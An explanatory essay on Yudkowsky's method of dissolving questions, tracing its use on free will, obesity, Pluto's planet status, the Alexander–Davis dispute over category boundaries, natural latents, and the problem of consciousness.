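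Byrnes's answer starts with the brain, which constantly tries to predict what it will sense next. A rock in your hand soon stops surprising you, and you don't try to predict each speck of television static, but a live mouse keeps surprising you however long you watch it. People then treat "surprising" as a property of the mouse, much as they treat "funny" as a property of a joke. Byrnes calls this supposed property "vitalistic force" and notes the resemblance to the mind projection fallacy.

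A child who then turns to its own mind finds plans appearing there that it couldn't have predicted, though they tend to lead to things it wants. It concludes that something inside it has the same force and does the wanting. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. In this picture the Active Self is unpredictable by nature, not just because we lack information about it, so trying to imagine a deterministic mechanism underneath it is like trying to imagine a square circle.

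Both men could be right, since Yudkowsky mainly explains why several options feel open, while Byrnes explains why it feels wrong for anything to settle the choice in advance. But one of Byrnes's examples is awkward for Yudkowsky. Someone who is trying to quit smoking empties his father's bag, takes the cigarette from the bottom and puts everything back. He has planned several steps ahead, yet he wouldn't say he had exercised his free will, and might even say he did it "unthinkingly". According to Byrnes, he never thought of *himself* getting a cigarette, a thought that would have put him off. Yudkowsky could reply that the man never weighed whether to do it, so by Yudkowsky's account he shouldn't have felt free either. Byrnes admits the case doesn't fit his own account neatly.

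Some readers couldn't find an Active Self in their own minds. One of them also remembered being baffled that other people find it strange to imagine digital copies of themselves. If Byrnes is right, people like this should be less troubled by determinism than most, a prediction worth testing. In January 2026 he dropped his original term, "homunculus", and said he had failed to appreciate how much people's ideas of themselves vary. The last post in the series, *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, revised in July 2026, covers how to think about willpower and self-control without these intuitions. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the series favourably in *Practically-A-Book Review*.

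### Is obesity a disease?

Alexander had tried the method himself in May 2010, on a question with more practical consequences. *Diseased thinking* is about Sandy, a fictional, severely obese woman. Her husband tells her to eat less and go to the gym. Her doctor says obesity is mostly genetic and recommends a diet pill and a talk with a surgeon. Her sister considers obesity a perfectly valid way to live. Alexander concentrates on the husband and the doctor, who disagree about whether obesity is a disease.

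Alexander lists six things that people expect of a disease: it has a biological cause, it is involuntary, rare and unpleasant, it is clearly separate from normal variation, and doctors treat it with things like drugs or radiation. Cancer meets all six. Sandy's obesity is a mixed case, like the palladium egg. It arguably has a biological cause, is unpleasant and has medical treatments, but it would be hard to argue for the other three. Alexander thinks that once you have said this, there is no further fact about whether obesity is *really* a disease.

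Unlike the label for the egg, the label for Sandy's condition still matters to people. The disguised queries are whether she deserves blame and whether she may seek medical treatment. Alexander had met several doctors who were uncomfortable suggesting gastric bypass surgery even to patients who needed it, because they thought it was wrong to use medicine on a problem of character.

He proposes to answer these two questions directly. On blame, he says we should condemn people for a condition if doing so reduces it enough to justify the hurt feelings, and otherwise sympathise. Shouting at a lazy person might get them to work, but it won't shrink a cancer patient's tumour. For obesity, this rule replaces a dispute about a word with a question that someone could study, and the answer may vary from person to person.

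Alexander thinks people should have whatever treatment works. Some object that an easy cure keeps patients from learning personal responsibility. He replies that nobody wants to get schoolchildren addicted to heroin so that they can learn responsibility by quitting.

I find the change of question more convincing than the answers.

Whatever else they believe, the husband and the doctor would do better to argue about blame and surgery than about the word "disease". But Alexander's rule for blame assumes that all behaviour has biological causes and that punishment is worthwhile only for its effects, and he concedes that most people would reject the philosophy behind it. Someone who thinks people deserve blame for what they freely do will still want to know whether Sandy could help being obese, and that raises the question of free will again.

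### How widely the method spread

Alexander later took a similar approach to politics. In *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014), he asks readers whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. He says few people find the question puzzling, although it isn't about any particular fact, moral principle or policy. Alexander, who says he knows nothing about neural nets, draws a diagram in which Israel, Palestine and Noam Chomsky are nodes that people feel good or bad about. Chomsky supports the Palestinians, so someone who likes both him and Israel will tend to like Palestine more or Chomsky less. The nodes affect one another directly until they settle, so the diagram is closer to Network 1 than to the network in Yudkowsky's explanation.

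At the start of *Categorisation and Concepts*, a section in a collection of his essays, Alexander says you can get a reputation as a daring thinker by pasting *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* into different arguments and changing a few words. He then says, partly joking, "It is the solution to something like 25% of extant philosophical problems."

More than a hundred posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to *Dissolving the Question*, the latest from July 2026. They cover subjects such as personal identity, the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in probability, and whether chatbots are conscious. *Diseased thinking* has the most votes. A link doesn't show that the writer used the method, but some readers did attempt the free will homework. One posted a "Solution to the free will homework problem" in 2019, and a 2021 post offers "A cognitive algorithm for 'free will'".

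## How a dissolution goes wrong and how to tell

### When the explanation is only a slogan

The essay's title is easy to imitate. In 2011 a LessWrong reader started a list of other things that might be how some algorithm feels from inside. The reader first proposed that believing in essences is how a classifier feels, free will is how an action-chooser feels, and self-esteem is how a status calculation feels. Other readers added to the list and soon disagreed about depression, which one described as how a major re-evaluation of strategy feels and another as how broken hardware feels.

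Depression may well cover several conditions, as a third reader pointed out. But the first entry implies that the brain is working as it should and the second that it isn't, and neither helps anyone choose between them. If an explanation sounds just as plausible when you put in a different algorithm, that is a good sign it's a slogan. The blegg explanation is better because replacing Network 2 with Network 1 should make the leftover question disappear.

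The argument about depression improved when someone asked why re-evaluating a strategy would ever lead to suicide. A defender suggested that suicide might free resources for more successful relatives. Another reader replied that suicide should then be much less likely among people without relatives, which someone could check. The defender searched briefly, found no evidence either way, and became less confident.

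Slogans can still be useful starting points. One entry said that fun is how learning a skill feels, and someone objected that drinking with friends is fun and teaches no skill. Another reader brought in an idea from game design, that players like games they can partly predict. Fun might then be how it feels to expect that you'll learn to predict something. This is only a sketch, but you can use it to predict which games people will find boring.

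A slogan can also remove the feeling that a question remains without explaining that feeling. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky says that you will know when you have finished, but admits that you can think you have finished when you haven't. His test of looking for any remaining dissatisfaction therefore catches only some failures. It also helps to ask what shouldn't happen if the explanation is true.

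### When the question has an answer

Someone who knows only a rock's colour and lustre may wonder if it is really gold. A chemist can tell them, so it would be a mistake to explain instead how their mind produces the feeling of a question.

Yudkowsky allowed for such cases in the comments under his essay, saying that many real things have a "causal essence". Cat DNA, for example, doesn't mix with dog DNA, and it produces all the surface features we use to tell cats from dogs. If an animal had a cat's DNA but looked like a dog, "is it really a cat?" would be a sensible question, and the answer would help you predict its offspring. He added that Naive Bayes often works well even where nothing like a central cause exists, so a category's usefulness for prediction doesn't prove that it has a hidden cause.

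A reader of *Neural Categories* applied this to the factory. Features that go together as reliably as a blegg's probably have a common cause, such as one geological process that makes bleggs and another that makes rubes. "Is it really a blegg?" could then mean "Which process made it?" The worker with the palladium egg has checked everything on Yudkowsky's list and still doesn't know which process made the egg.

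The egg's origin would then be one more observable to check before dissolving the question. If people could be wrong about the answer and later discover their mistake, that is a useful sign of a hidden cause.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a related question: when must two minds that make the same predictions also share a concept? A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes directly, like the value of the central unit. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities for two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Two conditions matter:

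- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. This is the assumption that Naive Bayes makes about features.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

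They assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They then prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must contain anything that X₁ and X₂ both reveal, or it wouldn't fully explain the link between them. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each be enough to determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

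The result also holds approximately, with the error measured in bits of uncertainty. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, and most of that comes from coins that are close to fair.

The same calculation works for bleggs, using the illustrative numbers from the table of odds. Before looking at an object, the worker has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is a blegg or a rube. Colour alone reduces this to about 0.29 bits, colour and shape together to 0.12, and the other three features together to 0.03. If you treat these two groups of features as X₁ and X₂, "blegg" is close to a natural latent. Any other model that fully explained the link between the two groups would have to contain something close to it.

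A good category, one that very different minds would share, can still leave the odd cases unsettled, and those are the cases people argue about. About four-fifths of the 0.12 bits comes from the one object in ten whose colour and shape disagree.

Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts. Some statisticians are wary of treating latent variables as real. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's warning that they "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". This is true of an exact natural latent, since you can calculate it from either observable. It gives Alice and Bob a reason to share a word but adds no fact about the egg. Cat DNA is the better reason not to dissolve a question, because it is an additional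 fact.

### Pluto and the fight over a word

Pluto is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a leftover question. We know where it is, where it's going, its shape and its mass, but is it a planet? The International Astronomical Union had voted on this in Prague in August 2006. According to its press release of 24 August, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the third condition, which isn't among the facts Yudkowsky lists, as a commenter on the essay later pointed out.

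Even so, the astronomers in Prague had to decide which facts should count, not find out what was near Pluto. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) explains that they already knew by the turn of the millennium that Pluto had thousands of icy neighbours. In 2005 a team found Eris, which is about 25% more massive than Pluto, and it became hard to call one a planet and not the other. The astronomers voted 237 to 157 to make Pluto the prototype of a new class, then rejected the name "Plutonian objects" for it by 186 votes to 183.

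The IAU's 2006 vote on the definition of "planet" didn't end the argument. The definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, so it leaves out the roughly 6,000 known planets of other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018. The 2006 definition also requires a planet to have cleared its orbit, but Ravi Kumar Kopparapu, a planetary scientist at NASA, told National Geographic that not even Earth or Jupiter has done so, since asteroids lie along or near both orbits. On the twentieth anniversary of the vote, ntv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) reported that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wanted Pluto to be a planet again.

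Paul Byrne, a planetary scientist, is a difficult case for the essay. In Cooper's *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (2026), he says that Pluto is a planet but accepts that the debate is partly about words, because "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto." He sees no benefit in leaving Pluto out, and he doesn't seem confused about his own categories.

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of dispute a "metalinguistic negotiation". Two people use a word in different senses, and by doing so each argues for how everyone *should* use it. One of their examples is a dispute over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides know how fast he ran, but they disagree about what deserves the honour that comes with the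 word "athlete".

Giving each side its own word is a good way to detect such a case. Albert and Barry lose nothing by switching to "alberzle" and "bargulum". But suppose two people agree on exactly what an interrogator did to a prisoner and disagree about whether it was torture. Neither will happily accept a new word, because the law bans *torture*. Yudkowsky's best reply is probably that "what should this word cover?" is another disguised query. But that question is about what to do, so checking more features of the act won't answer it.

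Sometimes "really" has a meaning of its own. *Dual Character Concepts and the Normative Dimension of Conceptual Representation* (Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman, 2013) discusses a person who runs experiments and publishes papers but doesn't care about finding the truth. It sounds natural to say that she is a scientist in one sense, but that if you think about what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one at all. Someone who has no scientific job but always follows the evidence might be a "true scientist". People don't use "second cousin" in two senses like this.

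Across five experiments, the researchers found evidence that people judge membership in some categories by two standards: a set of concrete features and the values those features are supposed to serve. A person can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Someone who knows what a woman's job is and still asks whether she is *really* a scientist may be asking what she cares about, which they don't yet know.

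### Can a category be wrong?

Even if people can choose what a word covers, some choices can be better than others. Scott Alexander and Zack Davis, both LessWrong writers, have disagreed about how far this freedom to choose goes.

In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), Alexander imagines telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon wants to know whether whale oil belongs under his ministry for sea creatures, which has the ships, or his ministry for land animals, which has the horses. He doesn't care about the whale's genes or tiny hairs. For his purposes a whale is a fish, and Alexander says he makes no factual error. Alexander compares categories to national borders, which can be foolish but not false. Turkey owned a tomb inside Syria because it mattered to the Turks, even though this made the map a little odd.

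Alexander then applies this to gender. He says most people seem to use chromosomes to settle unusual cases, though they would probably still call someone with XY chromosomes a woman if her body didn't respond to male hormones. The transgender movement proposes using self-identification instead. Alexander thinks neither rule is true or false and we should consider what each one does for people. When he wrote this, he had just admitted a transgender patient to a psychiatric hospital. The man was suicidal and injuring himself out of distress at his body. Alexander argues that if accepting someone's identity can save a life, it is worth having a slightly unusual boundary.

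Davis replied with *Blegg Mode*, a story set in the blegg factory, where someone has altered rubes to look like bleggs. The altered objects are blue, furry and egg-shaped, but they are hard, don't glow, and usually contain palladium. The worker at first counts them as bleggs out of respect for whoever altered them, but then finds that she needs a third category because she can't make the same predictions about them as about other bleggs. Readers recognised an allegory about transgender people. Davis acknowledged the allusion, but said nobody should apply the story to another situation without a good argument that the two are alike.

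He put the general argument into numbers in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). Suppose a whole number from 1 to 8 is picked at random, and your penalty for a guess is the square of your error. With no hint, the best guess is 4.5 and the average penalty is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the average penalty only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both hints rule out half of the numbers, but the second is much more useful if you care about getting close.

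Davis thinks the comparison with borders fails because moving a category's boundary can make predictions worse. Nobody's predictions got worse when the United States bought Alaska, but if a sorting machine starts to label some rubes as "bleggs", the next machine will wear out its drill trying to extract vanadium from them. He agrees that our values affect which features we want to predict. We group cyanide with hemlock as "poison" because we care about human health. Once we have chosen the features, however, the data determine which categories predict them best. Davis says that choosing a less accurate category for some other reason, such as a higher price for bleggs, works the same way as sometimes lying.

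One reader objected that nobody is deceived if everyone knows the new definition. Davis answered that you could say the same of a liar whose rate of lying everyone knows. Another reader imagined a "neural fireplace", a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. The reader argued that if people want it for the same reasons they want an ordinary fireplace, calling it a fireplace tells you something true about what they value. "Trans women are women", the reader suggested, may likewise express that people don't distinguish between trans women and other women in most circumstances. Davis replied that people should then argue that the shared features are the ones that matter, instead of arguing that someone will be sad otherwise.

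A critic of *Blegg Mode* doubted that the story fits its subject. Chromosomes rarely matter to anyone except a doctor or a person hoping to have children, and it isn't always easy to tell that someone is transgender. The critic thought it would be just as reasonable to keep the two usual categories, treat their edges as fuzzy, and include trans people in the gender they have adopted. Others might keep the two categories and classify by sex at birth, or add a third category. The critic considered none of these choices flatly wrong.

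Alexander later added a note to his essay saying he hadn't meant that any definition will do. He said the facts usually suggest a few plausible definitions, and the penalties get worse as you move away from them. This brings him fairly close to Davis, who accepts that his mathematics can't determine which features should count. They still differ on whether kindness to the person being classified is a good reason to choose a category. Davis is right that a label can mislead people who rely on it, but it hardly seems deceptive when everyone understands it and has no false expectations. Saying "it's only a category" doesn't establish how often that is the case, which will differ between a hospital and an office.

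### When the explanation takes feeling for granted

The title *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* assumes that an algorithm feels like something. One LessWrong reader asked whether we have any good reason to think so. The assumption matters little for most of Yudkowsky's examples. You can replace "it feels as if there is a question" with "the person judges that there is a question and keeps trying to answer it", and the explanation of the blegg still works.

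Consciousness is different because the question is about feeling itself. If someone asks why brain activity comes with experience at all, answering "that is how the brain's algorithm feels from inside" uses the idea they wanted explained. The answer fails the fourth step of Yudkowsky's procedure, which is to check that each piece of the explanation is clear.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2018) discussed a more careful version in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. The "hard problem" is to explain why physical processes give rise to experience, and the meta-problem is to explain why we *think* there is a hard problem. Saying that consciousness is puzzling is a behavior, so it should be possible to explain it by describing what happens in people's brains, without assuming that they are conscious. Such an explanation is close to what Yudkowsky asks of a dissolution.

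Illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, think that solving the meta-problem would leave nothing more to explain. In their view, experience only seems to have special qualities that no physical account could capture. A common objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. Illusionists reply that "seems" means only that the brain represents things in a certain way and leads us to make certain judgements. This reply is the best available defence of the method, because it removes the circular use of "feels".

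Chalmers takes illusionism seriously but rejects it. He argues that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if it were true. Illusionists deny that pain involves the kind of feeling he means. Chalmers also sees a difficulty for his own side. If we can fully explain why people believe in consciousness without mentioning consciousness, it would be an odd coincidence if the belief were true.

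In May 2011, a LessWrong writer called orthonormal tried to dissolve a well-known version of the problem, the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that the physical facts weren't all the facts.

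Orthonormal's posts describe a much simpler mind called Martha, a network of linked nodes. She can report on only a small part of the network and can deliberately change only some of its links. Reading about red gives her new facts, but it can't change the network in the way that seeing red does. When she sees red, she notices a large change that she can't put into words, so she says she has learned something indescribable. Martha is purely physical, so when Mary says the same thing, it isn't evidence that she has found a non-physical fact.

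That is a good reply to anyone who relies on Mary's reaction alone, but it is much less effective against someone who asks whether there is anything it is like to *be* Martha when she sees red. An illusionist and Chalmers could agree on every link in Martha's network and still disagree about what is left to explain. The illusionist will say that her judgements are all there is to explain, while Chalmers would say that the posts have explained only why she talks as she does.
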